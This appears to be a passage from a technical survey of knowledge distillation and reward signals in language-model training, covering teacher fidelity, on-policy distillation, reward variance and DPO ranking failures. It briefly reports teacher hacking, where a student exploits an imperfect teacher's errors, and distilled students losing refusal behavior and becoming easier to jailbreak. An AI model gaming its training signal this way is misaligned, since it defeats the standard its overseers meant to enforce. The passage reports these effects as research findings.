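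The gains from distilling on the full training data are harder to credit to the teacher. Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2025), in *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, trained more than 4,000 models on images, audio and text. One control replaced the teacher with a fake one that gave every answer the same probability, and this often produced the most accurate students. On one image collection, ordinary training reached 64.0 percent accuracy, the best distilled students 64.4 percent, and the best students of the fake teacher 65.7 percent.

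The distilled students in that comparison had nonetheless become more like their teacher. They disagreed with it on 13.6 percent of test images, against 19.6 percent for an independently trained model. Most of the new agreement was on images the teacher got wrong, where agreement rose by about 12 points. Some of this asymmetry is expected, because independently trained models already agree on many correct answers, which leaves less room for agreement to rise there. Still, the students did copy their teacher, and this improved their accuracy no more than an uninformative teacher could. So at full data, whether accuracy improves doesn't show whether a student has copied its teacher.

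### Language models

Lanzillotta and colleagues found that distillation on image tasks makes the student's internal features more like the teacher's. In language models, however, they found that the distilled student's features were often less like the teacher's than those of a student trained without a teacher. Language models also write long answers, so a student can reach the same result through different steps.

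Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, distilled Qwen and Llama models with up to 14 billion parameters into smaller ones and tested them on 19 tasks. The smallest Qwen student, with 0.5 billion parameters, improved by 10.4 percent on mathematics, while the one with 7 billion improved by 0.2 percent. The researchers also measured the rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, between how often students agreed with their teacher and how well they performed. On six mathematics tasks, the correlation was always negative, from −0.09 to −0.63, but statistically significant on only two. On eight commonsense tasks, it ranged from −0.32 to 0.21 and was never significant.

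The similarity between a student's written reasoning and the teacher's was no better a guide, with correlations between −0.25 and 0.01 on the mathematics tasks. This measure counts shared runs of words, and two sound derivations can share few of them, but a measure based on meaning gave almost the same ranking. A more serious weakness is that these comparisons appear to pool students of different sizes. Ramesh and colleagues found that larger students gained less and also agreed less with their teachers, so size may hide or distort the link between gains and agreement.

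Students still needed informative probabilities from the teacher, even though the best students were not its closest copies. When Ramesh and colleagues added random noise to the teacher's logits, a little noise lowered scores by a few points, but a large amount reduced one student's accuracy on mathematics from 55.9 to 5.9 percent.

### Noisy teachers in on-policy distillation

In on-policy distillation, the teacher gives feedback on every token the student writes, which could make the student a closer copy. But the teacher has to evaluate text it would not have written itself. *Does On-Policy Distillation Really Distill?* (Ding and Zhang, 2026) examined how reliable this feedback is on 500 mathematics questions, using one correct and one incorrect answer to each from a Qwen3 student with 1.7 billion parameters. The paper defines feedback as *noisy* if it would make a correct final answer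 less likely or an incorrect one more likely.

Larger teachers gave noisy signals more often, in 30.6 percent of cases at 4 billion parameters, 34.7 percent at 30 billion, and 50.6 percent at 235 billion. The largest teacher gave a negative signal to about 97 percent of final answers, whether right or wrong. Ding and Zhang attribute this to the growing mismatch between the student's writing style and the teacher's.

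They then trained one student on all its answers, one only on answers with noisy signals, and one only on answers without them. All three improved at a similar rate and reached about the same accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems. By itself this is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Ding and Zhang define noisy signals using only the tokens of the final answer. The thousands of tokens before it may have received useful feedback even in the "noisy" group.

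Ding and Zhang then dropped the teacher and gave the same negative signal of −0.5 to the 20 percent of tokens in each answer that the student had considered least likely. This worked about as well as distillation, whereas a fixed positive signal of +0.2 made the student produce garbled text. Lowering a token's probability mostly raises the alternatives the student already favored, so the procedure makes the student less likely to produce improbable text. When they made the signal stronger at points where the student was uncertain, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 13.4 to 48.9 percent, compared with 32.1 percent for distillation from the 4-billion-parameter teacher. The same model scores 46.6 percent without any of this training if it is allowed to reason at length before answering, so the training made the student use an ability it largely had already.

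*Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (Sriraman, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a theoretical explanation for one kind of noise tolerance. It models a teacher that follows a good policy but has a fixed probability of making a random move at each step. If a student learns from this teacher's complete answers, the number of answers it needs grows exponentially with their length. With a 20 percent chance of a random move at each step, only about one 31-step answer in a thousand contains no random moves. If the student writes its own answers and asks the teacher what it would do at each step, the number grows only polynomially, because one bad suggestion no longer ruins the rest of the answer.

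But the proof assumes either that the kind of noise is known, or that the good policy always makes the same choice and the noise is limited and spread over many alternatives. Random errors of this sort average out, but a teacher's consistent preference for a wrong answer does not. The almost uniformly negative signals from Ding and Zhang's largest teacher are not random noise either. A student can also exploit a consistent error, as in teacher hacking, where it matches an imperfect teacher more closely while getting worse by the standard the teacher was meant to represent.

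### The teacher still matters

In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) show that the choice of teacher matters a great deal, which suggests that on-policy distillation does more than suppress unlikely tokens. They took a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had improved through reinforcement learning and distilled it with its own checkpoint from before that training as the teacher. The student fell back almost exactly to its earlier performance. When they instead used a 7-billion-parameter teacher from the same family that scored slightly higher than the student, the student declined to the same level along nearly the same path.

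The first of these results fits Stanton and colleagues' finding that copying works when the student starts close to the teacher's weights. That finding can't explain the second result, because the student and teacher are different sizes. Li and colleagues infer that the two teachers, which had the same kind of training, gave nearly the same token probabilities on the student's text even though their scores differed. The student copied those probabilities and lost what it had learned from rewards.

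Their other experiments support the same conclusion. Teachers that had gone through additional reinforcement learning passed on much more of their advantage than teachers that were merely larger. The overlap between the student's and teacher's most likely tokens rose from 72 to 91 percent in successful runs but hardly changed in failed ones.

High overlap can be misleading, however. *When Students Fail to Learn from Teachers* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes *spurious agreement*, in which the student's next-token probabilities overlap closely with the teacher's while the student's answers grow long and repetitive. On-policy agreement is measured only on text the student writes. Once that text starts repeating, more repetition is easy to predict, so the two models can agree at every step of an answer the teacher would never have begun.

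Zhang and colleagues trace the failure to tokens that the teacher considers likely but the student almost never writes. In a simplified model, they show that an update changes a sampled token's probability p in proportion to the teacher's signal times p(1 − p)², up to a factor of two. For the same signal, the change is on the order of a hundred times larger for a token with a probability of 50 percent than for one at 0.1 percent. In one pair of models, the student ended its answers with a token to which the teacher gave almost no probability. Training strongly suppressed that token but did not teach the student to end its answers the way the teacher does.

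Because all tokens share the same weights, that one mismatch also disturbed the other tokens. It accounted for 32 percent of the influence that 200 sampled positions had on one another. A token's probability nearly always moved in the direction of the teacher's signal when an update covered only that token's position, but it did so only about half the time in ordinary training.

These experiments are compatible if distillation can improve a student in two ways. First, the student can learn something the teacher has learned. Closer copying then helps, as it did with scarce data, ensembles and teachers fresh from reinforcement learning. Second, the procedure can improve the student whichever teacher is used, by softening the student's targets or suppressing its improbable tokens. Ding and Zhang's student had a lot to gain in the second way. Li and colleagues' student had already been through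 reinforcement learning and probably had less to gain that way, so the effect of the particular teacher was easy to see. Ramesh and colleagues' comparisons may mix the two, which would leave little correlation between agreement with the teacher and performance.

### Accuracy and values

A student that beats its teacher has not copied it exactly. If the teacher is right on 70 percent of questions and the student on 75 percent, they disagree on somewhere between 5 and 55 percent, and the scores alone don't show how much. Weak-to-strong training, where a capable student learns from a less capable teacher, depends on the student departing from the teacher where the teacher is wrong.

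The disagreements may all be improvements, but only as measured by the test. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) uses the term *retention assumption* for the mistaken inference that a student that matches its teacher's score must also have kept the properties that made the teacher reliable. Training constrains only the outputs it compares, on the inputs it uses, so a student can keep the teacher's accuracy but lose its sense of when to express doubt, when to refuse, or which minority views to mention.

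Students can lose safety behavior during distillation. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that distillation on harmless instructions generally made students more vulnerable to attacks meant to elicit harmful answers. For a Qwen student, the success rate of these attacks rose by about 13 percentage points when the training text used the model's standard chat format. The harmless examples did little to reinforce the student's existing tendency to refuse harmful requests.

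These properties also don't all change in the same direction, so no single score can represent the rest. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares models distilled from a reasoning teacher with ordinary instruction-tuned models. On harmless prompts, the distilled models produced toxic output more often (20.3 against 17.7 percent) and stereotyped more often (10.5 against 4.9 percent). In one privacy test, though, they leaked information less often (5.1 against 22.4 percent). Because these comparisons are with other models and not with the teacher, they don't settle which changes the students inherited.

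Even very high fidelity can leave a value untested. Suppose a teacher refuses one prompt in a thousand because answering would be dangerous. A student that never refuses can still agree with it on 99.9 percent of prompts. Wang proposes naming the properties that matter for the student's intended use and comparing the two models on inputs chosen to reveal them. For refusals, that means testing both models on the rare prompts that would be dangerous to answer.

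## How much of a judgment passes through a score or a verdict

A score or verdict on a whole answer contains none of the dark knowledge in a teacher's full set of probabilities, which limits what a policy can learn from any single judgment. But a policy can learn much more from some signals than from others of the same size, because learning also depends on which answers the policy writes and how far apart the teacher scores them.

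### Upper limits in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A pass-or-fail verdict therefore carries at most 1 bit. A ranking of eight answers picks out one of 8! = 40,320 possible orders, so it carries at most log2(40,320), or about 15.3 bits. That is enough to include information nobody meant to send, such as a judge's hidden traits. A teacher that gives feedback on every token can send far more. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, just naming the best next token takes up to 17.2 bits.

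| Signal for eight answers of 1,000 tokens each | Upper limit |
|---|---|
| Pass or fail for each answer | 8 bits |
| A full ranking | 15.3 bits |
| The best token at every position | about 138,000 bits |
| Probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every position | higher still, depending on numerical precision |

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* uses this kind of count to predict that reinforcement learning needs very little capacity. One run trained on about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 answers each, which comes to about 320,000 bits at one bit per answer. LoRA freezes a model's weights and trains small matrices added to them. Its smallest version adds about 3 million parameters to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and in these runs it learned as well as training the whole network.

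These figures are upper limits on what a student can learn from each judgment. A predictable verdict carries less than one bit. If a student solves 1 percent of its problems, each verdict carries 0.08 bits on average. An unpredictable signal can also be unrelated to the answer's quality. A coin flip for each answer carries a full bit, and *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (Agnihotri and Kapoor, 2026) used coin flips as a control. The paper trained a small Qwen model on mathematics several times, changing only the reward. Checking answers against the key raised the model's accuracy on test problems from 72.2 to 76.9 percent. Coin-flip rewards raised it by 0.65 points, which was not statistically significant.

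The signals that can carry the most information may also carry mostly irrelevant information. The essay *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out that predicting every token in a text teaches a model a great deal, but little of it bears on whether an answer succeeds, whereas the very few bits in a reward are all about success. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, uses this difference to explain why reinforcement learning can produce large gains in as few as ten steps, and why it often works better than imitating the model's own successful answers. The argument assumes the reward measures the right thing.

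Denser signals can still shorten training a lot. Thinking Machines Lab trained a model on mathematics by reinforcement learning for 70 steps, then used the result as the teacher in on-policy distillation, with the original model as the student. The student reached the teacher's level in fewer than 10 steps. The comparison favors distillation, because reinforcement learning had already found a good policy and the student started from the same weights as its teacher had.

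### What a score leaves out

A low score doesn't show which part of an answer was at fault, why it was wrong, or what would have been better. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same credit, as *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* (2026) notes, so if one step in ten is faulty, a low score makes the nine sound steps less likely too. *STRIDE* (2026) notes that answers with quite different errors can get the same score. With enough samples, reinforcement learning can partly distinguish sound steps from faulty ones, because sound steps appear more often in successful answers.

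Feedback on every token can show where an answer went wrong. In an example from Thinking Machines Lab, the correct answer to a question about ice cubes in a frying pan is zero, because they melt. The student treated the question as pure arithmetic. The teacher's probabilities penalized the tokens that began the misleading phrases, but not the wrong final answer, which was predictable from the text before it. The signal therefore located the error without explaining it, and on the final answer alone it was less informative than a simple "wrong".

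A judge can also locate the error in a solution, but that information may not reach the student. Agnihotri and Kapoor had their judge identify the step containing the first error, and it did so more accurately than a 7-billion-parameter model built for that purpose. They used its output to measure progress, defined as the expected share of steps before the first error. A wrong ten-step solution whose first error is in step 7 has a progress of 0.6 and earns half of that, 0.3, instead of zero.

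Partial credit of this kind helps when every sampled answer fails. GRPO compares each score with the group's average, so a group of eight zeros provides no training signal. If a student succeeds 5 percent of the time, 66 percent of its groups of eight contain no correct answer. But the progress score is still one number for the whole solution, so it doesn't identify step 7 as the problem. Training on 1,758 problems that the starting model mostly failed led to 75.3 percent test accuracy with the answer key alone and 75.7 percent with added credit for progress, a difference well within the noise.

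### Why one-off verdicts drive scores apart

DPO's loss on one comparison is −log sigmoid(gap), where the gap is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The loss is 0.13 at a gap of 2, 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.00005 at a gap of 10. It never reaches zero, so training can always lower it by widening the gap.

Repeated verdicts on the same pair would stop the gap from widening. If ten people compare the same two answers and seven prefer A, the best-fitting gap is log(7/3), or 0.85, because a wider gap would make the three dissenting verdicts too unlikely. But preference datasets usually have only one verdict per pair, and a single verdict is always unanimous, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. A larger β slows the widening but doesn't stop it.

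An infinite gap requires the loser's probability to vanish, but it doesn't require the winner's to be high. Fisch and colleagues show where the probability can go instead by analyzing a toy model that picks each word independently. For example, such a model might have a vocabulary of "the", "cat", "dog" and "sat", all equally likely at first, and be trained to prefer "the cat sat" to "the dog sat". The sentences differ in one word, so DPO raises the logit of "cat" and lowers that of "dog". When these reach 3 and −3, the model writes "cat cat cat" 75 percent of the time, and the probability of "the cat sat" has fallen from 1.6 to 0.2 percent. The loss has improved throughout, because the probability of "the dog sat" has fallen by a much larger factor.

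Real language models take context into account, so they won't necessarily fail this way. But the example shows that a verdict constrains only the relation between two answers, and everything else depends on the model and the training procedure.

### What graded scores add

The regression of Fisch and colleagues gives each gap a finite target. For two answers y1 and y2, this distillation loss is

[ r(x,y1) − r(x,y2) − β log( π(y1|x) π_ref(y2|x) / ( π(y2|x) π_ref(y1|x) ) ) ]²

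The first two terms are the reward model's gap, and the last is the policy's implicit-reward gap. If the reward model's gap is 1.5, the loss is 0.25 for an implicit gap of 1, zero for a gap of 1.5, and 72.25 for a gap of 10. The method doesn't need verdicts on its training pairs, because the reward model can score any two answers. Fisch and colleagues prove that if the pairs cover all possible answers, minimizing this loss produces the ideal policy under the KL penalty.

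The method's baselines were DPO and identity preference optimization (IPO). IPO trains on verdicts but aims for the same fixed gap on every pair, which avoids infinite gaps but treats a narrow win and a clear one alike.

The main experiment used summaries of Reddit posts. Fisch and colleagues trained an "oracle" reward model on human comparisons, relabeled all the pairs with it, and later used it to score the trained policies. They selected sets of 30,000 pairs in which the longer summary won between 20 and 80 percent of the time, depending on the set. In the full relabeled data, longer summaries won 61 percent of the time, so the sets at the low end misleadingly made the oracle appear to prefer short ones.

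Distillation beat DPO and IPO whenever longer summaries won in at most half of the pairs. In these cases, an ensemble of five reward models, trained on subsets with different proportions of long winners, generally did best. For each example, the method could follow whichever of the five best fitted the policy, and on data that favored short summaries this was often a model trained on data with the opposite bias. The ensemble therefore benefited because the researchers knew in advance that length was the problem. When longer summaries won in more than 60 percent of the pairs, a single reward model worked best, ahead of the ensemble, DPO and IPO.

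The single reward model was trained on the same 30,000 verdicts as DPO, so its graded scores contained no extra information about the oracle's preferences. It probably helped by combining evidence across similar pairs. When their verdicts conflict, a reward model tends to give the two responses in each pair similar scores, and the policy learns only a weak preference between them. The oracle was also a reward model, and its standards may be easier for another reward model to recover than people's would be.

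On a dataset of helpful and unhelpful answers with no added bias, the gain over DPO was small. The policy distilled from an ensemble of reward models beat the starting model in 65.8 percent of comparisons, against 65.6 percent for the policy distilled from a single reward model and 64.2 percent for DPO. In direct comparisons with DPO, the ensemble version won 49.7 percent of the time and lost 46.9 percent, while the single-model version won and lost 48.2 percent each. So graded scores mainly protected the policy against unrepresentative data.

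Signals richer than win-or-loss labels may also help small students. Kwon, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Distillation via Value based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that these labels often give too little information to a model with limited capacity. They add a reward based on the teacher's value function, which estimates how well an unfinished answer will turn out. This is a form of potential shaping, so it leaves DPO's optimal policy unchanged. It still improved results across several benchmarks and model sizes, which suggests that the extra information helped students get closer to that policy.

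Where an exact verdict is available, a graded estimate of it may add nothing. Agnihotri and Kapoor's judge, which did not see the answer key, gave each answer a probability of being correct. Training on these probabilities raised accuracy to 76.8 percent, about the same as training on the key. On the hard problems the judge was overconfident. It gave answers an average probability of 0.28, but only 17 percent were right. Accuracy there reached 74.1 percent, compared with 75.3 percent with the key, though the difference was not significant.

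### Why an accurate teacher can be slow

The size of the gaps also affects how fast a policy learns. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study this through *reward variance*, defined for a prompt x, a policy π and a reward model r as

Var(r) = average over y of [ r(x,y) − r̄(x) ]²

where the policy writes the answers y and r̄(x) is their average reward. It equals half the average squared gap between two answers that the policy writes independently. Ranking accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while reward variance depends on how far apart they are and on how often the student writes each answer.

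Suppose a student gives answers A and B equally often, and A is better. One teacher scores them 1 and 0, and another scores them 0.51 and 0.49. Both teachers have perfect ranking accuracy, but the reward variance is 0.25 with the first and 0.0001 with the second. In this two-answer case, the push on A's logit is p(1 − p) times the gap between the scores, where p is A's probability. The push is 0.25 with the first teacher and 0.005 with the second, which is 50 times weaker. Learning from the first teacher is also slow if the student gives A only 1 percent of the time, because the push is then 0.0099.

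Multiplying the second teacher's scores by 50 would fix this example, and Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Rescaling doesn't help when most of the spread in a teacher's scores comes from answers the student never writes. A reward model might score sensible answers five points above gibberish but place two sensible answers only 0.02 apart. GRPO divides by the standard deviation within each group, which enlarges such small gaps and any noise in them, but Razin and colleagues report that their conclusions hold for GRPO too.

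"What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?" proves that the time a policy needs to gain a given amount of reward, whether measured by the reward model or by the true reward, is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the variance in the reward model's scores for the initial policy's answers. A thousandfold drop in variance therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. The paper also constructs extreme cases in which training with a perfectly accurate reward model is arbitrarily slow, while training with an almost completely inaccurate one is fast because it scores one good answer far above all others. These cases assume that each answer has its own adjustable logit and that training follows the exact gradient.

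In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model as the gold standard and a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as the student. They trained five proxy reward models as teachers, each on a different mixture of the student's answers and other models' answers. They made a sixth teacher by compressing the gold model's scores without changing their order. It had perfect accuracy but a reward variance of 0.11, compared with 0.31 to 0.63 for the proxies. The proxies ranked 59 to 66 percent of the student's answer pairs correctly, yet less accurate teachers produced much faster gains in gold reward than the compressed one.

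After one pass through the prompts, the gain in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the student's answers. Its correlation with a measure combining the two was 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of teachers, one of them designed to be accurate and slow, so they don't show that accuracy is usually unimportant. Early in training, a proxy worked better than the gold reward. But with longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under proxies and sometimes fell.

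The best teacher also varied with the student when Razin and colleagues used four public reward models to train several Pythia and Llama students. One reward model had the highest variance for every student and produced the largest gains in its own score, but it was too inaccurate to produce the largest gains in gold reward.

Other experiments confirm that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test does not reliably predict how well it trains a policy. *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) reports that reward models with 1.8 and 7 billion parameters did about equally well on preference tests, but the larger one was much better at training policies. Raychev and colleagues found that judges that reasoned before choosing agreed with the gold model more often than judges that answered directly, but the direct judges trained better policies in seven of eight matched comparisons.

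Reward variance isn't a simple explanation for that last result, since both kinds of judge gave only verdicts. Raychev and colleagues point out that it matters which pairs a judge gets wrong, and that training discards pairs when a judge's verdicts in the two orders cancel out. Their two kinds of judge were also trained differently, and the gold model was a judge that answers directly, which may have favored other judges that do the same.

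### Whether teacher and student should share an origin

If a teacher has to tell the student's own answers apart, it might help for the teacher to come from the same model as the student. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RewardBench 2* with 17 reward models and one student, Tulu 3 8B SFT. They trained the student by PPO and, separately, used many reward models to choose the best of 16 answers from it. The results below leave out three deliberately poor teachers.

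| Reward models | Accuracy benchmark | Best-of-16 score | Score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine from the Tulu line, trained on similar prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Two from the Tulu line, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three from Llama Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The student scored 54.1 before PPO. The best-of-16 scores come from a different set of tasks, so the last two columns are not comparable. The Llama Instruct reward models were the most accurate and the best at choosing among finished answers, but PPO training with them gave the worst results. Lowering the KL penalty β from 0.05 to 0.0325 did not close the gap.

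Tulu 3 and Llama Instruct were both trained from the same pretrained Llama model and differ only in their later training, so the result doesn't show that teacher and student need a common base model. Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores on the student's initial answers, and the Llama Instruct reward models evidently got that order right. They may have failed in PPO because the gaps between their scores were too small, or because they incorrectly scored the new answers the student wrote as it changed during training.

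The results for the two Tulu reward models trained on other prompts suggest that a reward model's training data matters as well as its origin. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) supports this by comparing judges trained on answers from a Llama model, a larger Qwen model, or the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen student itself. Every judge improved on the kind of answers it had trained on, but the judges trained on other models' answers did not improve the student, even when those answers came from the same Qwen family. In Razin and colleagues' experiment, all five proxies started from the student's own initial weights, and those trained on more of the student's answers had higher reward variance. A shared origin may therefore help mostly because it makes a teacher familiar with text like the student's.

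The origin of a general-purpose judge seems to matter less, although the evidence is weaker. *MICA* (2026) trained four Qwen models for emotional-support conversations with judges from three model families. Rewards rose and then leveled off in all 12 runs, without instability. But each judge scored its own runs, so the rewards don't show that the resulting policies were equally good. *QUBRIC* (2026) kept its written rubrics fixed and changed the judge. A 32-billion-parameter judge did about as well as a 235-billion-parameter one and a leading commercial model. The largest open judge was slightly less likely to give every answer in a group the same grade, while the commercial judge favored long answers. A rubric gives every judge the same explicit standard, which may make the judge's origin less important.

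### Feedback in words

A written comment can include what a score leaves out. The comment "Line 12 uses a variable that was never defined; you probably meant *total*" locates the fault, explains it and suggests a repair. Whether the policy learns this information depends on how training uses the comment.

In *EnGRICH* (2026), human critiques help train a judge, which compares the policy's answers in a tournament. The answers' final ranks become the reward. The critiques can improve the ranking, but the policy receives only the ranks, not the critiques.

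Other methods pass the comment to the policy. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026), the model attempts a problem, reads feedback and tries again. Training then makes its first attempts more like its second ones, so that it eventually needs no feedback. The teacher is the same model after reading the feedback, and the student learns from complete corrected answers that it might rarely have found by itself.

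*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) uses feedback to assign credit within a failed answer. After reading the comment about line 12, the model would give the undefined name a lower probability and *total* a higher one, while the probabilities of most other tokens would change little. Training the student, which is the same model without the comment, to match these new probabilities turns one sentence into a signal for every token, including tokens the student didn't write. *From Generic Correlation to Input-Specific Credit in On-Policy Self Distillation* describes test cases, compiler errors and correct answers as other sources of such feedback.

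The policy can learn only as much from a comment as it can already use. A model that can't connect an error message to the faulty line will give almost the same probabilities with or without the message, however much information it contains.

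## Whether trained policies rank answers as their reward model does

A policy preserves its teacher's values in the weakest sense if it ranks the same answers in the same order. The teacher ranks answers by its scores. A policy has only probabilities, and the two ways of ranking answers from them can disagree.

### Probability and implicit reward

The simpler way to tell how a policy ranks two answers is to see which one it gives a higher probability. The alternative is to compare their implicit rewards, which DPO trains a policy to put in the right order. As *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) explains, accuracy by this measure is how often the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's is higher under the policy than under the reference model.

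Suppose the reference model is 100 times as likely to write a worse answer as the preferred one, and training triples the preferred answer's odds from 0.01 to 0.03. With β = 1, the preferred answer's implicit reward is then higher than the worse answer's by log 3, or about 1.10. The policy ranks the pair correctly by implicit reward, but it is still about 33 times as likely to write the worse answer.

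*AMaPO* (2025) treats the two measures as equivalent for most methods in the DPO family. But the example above shows that they can disagree for DPO itself, where they are certain to agree only if the reference model gives both answers the same probability. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) keeps the measures separate and uses probability, because a policy's probabilities determine what it writes. If a policy ranks two answers wrongly by probability, though, training may still have conveyed the teacher's judgment. The reference model may have favored the worse answer so strongly that even an ideal policy would still favor it.

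### The gap from the ideal

Chen and colleagues tested models that were current in 2024, including Llama 2 7B Chat, Gemma 7B IT and Zephyr 7B DPO. On common preference datasets, most models assigned probabilities that ranked the answers correctly in fewer than 60 percent of examples. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time with two answers, but less often on UltraFeedback, where a model had to put four answers in exactly the right order.

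To find out how much of this the training objective itself explains, Chen and colleagues calculated how an ideal policy would rank the same answers. If a share α of raters prefers an answer, the Bradley-Terry formula implies a reward gap of log(α/(1 − α)). Putting this gap into the ideal-policy formula gives

ideal odds = reference odds × (α / (1 − α))^(1/β)

where the odds are the preferred answer's probability divided by the other answer's. With reference odds of 0.01 and α = 0.75, the term in brackets is 3. At β = 0.1 it is raised to the tenth power, and the ideal odds are about 590, so the ranking flips. At β = 1 they are 0.03, and the ideal policy keeps the wrong ranking. The changeover is at a β of about 0.24. With a closer vote the ranking is harder to flip, and at α = 0.55 the ideal odds are only 0.07 even with β = 0.1.

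The comparison with real models used AlpacaFarm, a dataset for which the researchers could estimate α. They calculated the ideal accuracy over a range of β values, and the table gives the median.

| Model | Accuracy, length-normalized | Median ideal | Accuracy, not normalized | Median ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 54% | 98% | 42% | 99% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 53% | 97% | 42% | 99% |
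| Gemma 7B IT | 54% | 73% | 40% | 93% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 53% | 97% | 40% | 99% |

Length normalization matters because every extra token lowers an answer's probability, and people usually prefer the longer answer. Suppose a 150-token answer has an average probability of 0.6 per token and a 100-token answer has an average of 0.5. The longer answer is about 1,500 times less likely as a whole, even though its average per token is higher. This helps explain why the figures without normalization are below 50 percent. Normalizing makes the comparison fairer, but the normalized figures describe the models' behavior less well because nobody has a clear way to sample answers from normalized probabilities.

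The gap is large by either measure, but the ideal figures are on the high side. Where the raters were unanimous, Chen and colleagues set α just below 1, so the ideal policy almost always ranks the pair correctly. But a few raters can easily agree on a pair that would divide a larger group. The formula also assumes that the policy was trained perfectly on the test pairs, and the developers of these models are not known to have used those pairs. Part of the gap may therefore be a failure to generalize.

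The figures also measure how well policies agree with human raters, not with the reward models used to train those policies. If a reward model disagreed with the AlpacaFarm raters, a policy that copied it perfectly would score badly.

### Why DPO rarely flips a wrong ranking

Chen and colleagues' other main experiment avoids the problem of generalization by testing models on pairs they were trained on. They trained several models with DPO on Anthropic's comparisons of helpful and harmless answers and tracked how the models ranked 1,000 of the training pairs. In a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, DPO had corrected fewer than 10 percent of the initially wrong rankings by the time the loss on held-out data reached its minimum. The training loss still fell steadily, mostly because the model widened the gap between the two answers in pairs it already ranked correctly. Ranking accuracy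 improved substantially only long after the model had begun to overfit.

The loss can fall without a flip because it depends only on how far the odds have moved from the reference model's. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO ranks a pair correctly by probability exactly when its loss on that pair is at most

−log sigmoid(βc)

where c is the log of the ratio by which the reference model favors the wrong answer. Every pair starts with a loss of 0.69. With reference odds of 0.01, c is 4.6, and at β = 0.1 the ranking flips once the loss falls to 0.49, which is a modest improvement.

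In long answers, small differences between tokens add up to a much larger c. If two answers have 200 tokens each and their average log-probabilities per token differ by 0.25, c is 50. The loss then has to fall to 0.007, where the model's implicit rewards predict a 99.3 percent preference for the right answer. DPO's push on a pair is proportional to the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong verdict, so by then the push has shrunk to about a seventy-fifth of its initial strength. In the experiment, the pairs that were hardest to flip were much longer than the easy ones.

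If only 75 percent of people prefer the better answer, the ideal policy at β = 0.1 raises the log odds of that answer over the worse one by 11, far short of the 50 needed to reverse their ranking. So some wrong rankings remain because training stops early, and others because the objective gives so much weight to the reference model.

### Implicit rewards on new data

Ranking answers by implicit reward corrects for the probability the reference model already gave each answer, so it tests more cleanly what a policy learned from comparisons. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, trained an ordinary reward model and a DPO policy from the same starting model on the same comparisons. They repeated this for each combination of three starting models and three datasets, and tested both trained models on held-out data from the training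 dataset and on five other datasets. The accuracies, averaged over the nine combinations, were as follows.

| Source of the ranking | Same dataset | Other datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| DPO policy's implicit reward | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The ordinary reward model and the policy's implicit reward were equally accurate on familiar data. On new data, the ordinary reward model was more accurate in over 90 percent of the comparisons, but usually by only a few points. Both lost over 10 points of accuracy on new data, so most of the decline isn't caused by the reward being implicit.

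The small difference still mattered when Lin and colleagues used each kind of reward to label new data for further training. A small Gemma model had a win rate of 10.1 percent against GPT-4 after ordinary DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9 percent with labels from the reward model, but only to 11.1 percent with labels from the implicit reward.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, offer the explanation that implicit rewards depend more on the particular words in an answer than ordinary reward models do. An ordinary reward model computes its score from the network's internal representation of the whole answer. Answers with similar meanings tend to have similar representations, so when training raises the score of one, the scores of its paraphrases rise too. An implicit reward is built from the probabilities of individual tokens,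 and raising one token's probability leaves less for the others, including those with similar meanings.

Suppose a model can answer a question with one of four words, "Yes" (40 percent), "Certainly" (20 percent), "No" (30 percent) or "Hardly" (10 percent). Training on the comparison "Yes" over "No" raises the logit of "Yes" by 1 and lowers that of "No" by 1. The probability of "Yes" rises to 73 percent, while "Certainly" and "Hardly" each lose a third of their probability. Their implicit rewards fall by the same amount, so the model has learned nothing about which of them is better. Razin and colleagues prove that this happens with one-token answers whenever the network's internal representations stay fixed. The effect can be worse with longer answers, because making a preferred answer more likely can make its paraphrases less likely, and making a rejected answer less likely can make its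 paraphrases more likely.

Researchers tested this by training models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Ordinary reward models and implicit rewards both ranked the original phrases perfectly. With paraphrases, the ordinary reward models were still perfect, but the implicit rewards were right only about 2 percent of the time. Guessing would have given 50 percent, so training had taught the models with implicit rewards to rank paraphrased disagreement above paraphrased agreement.

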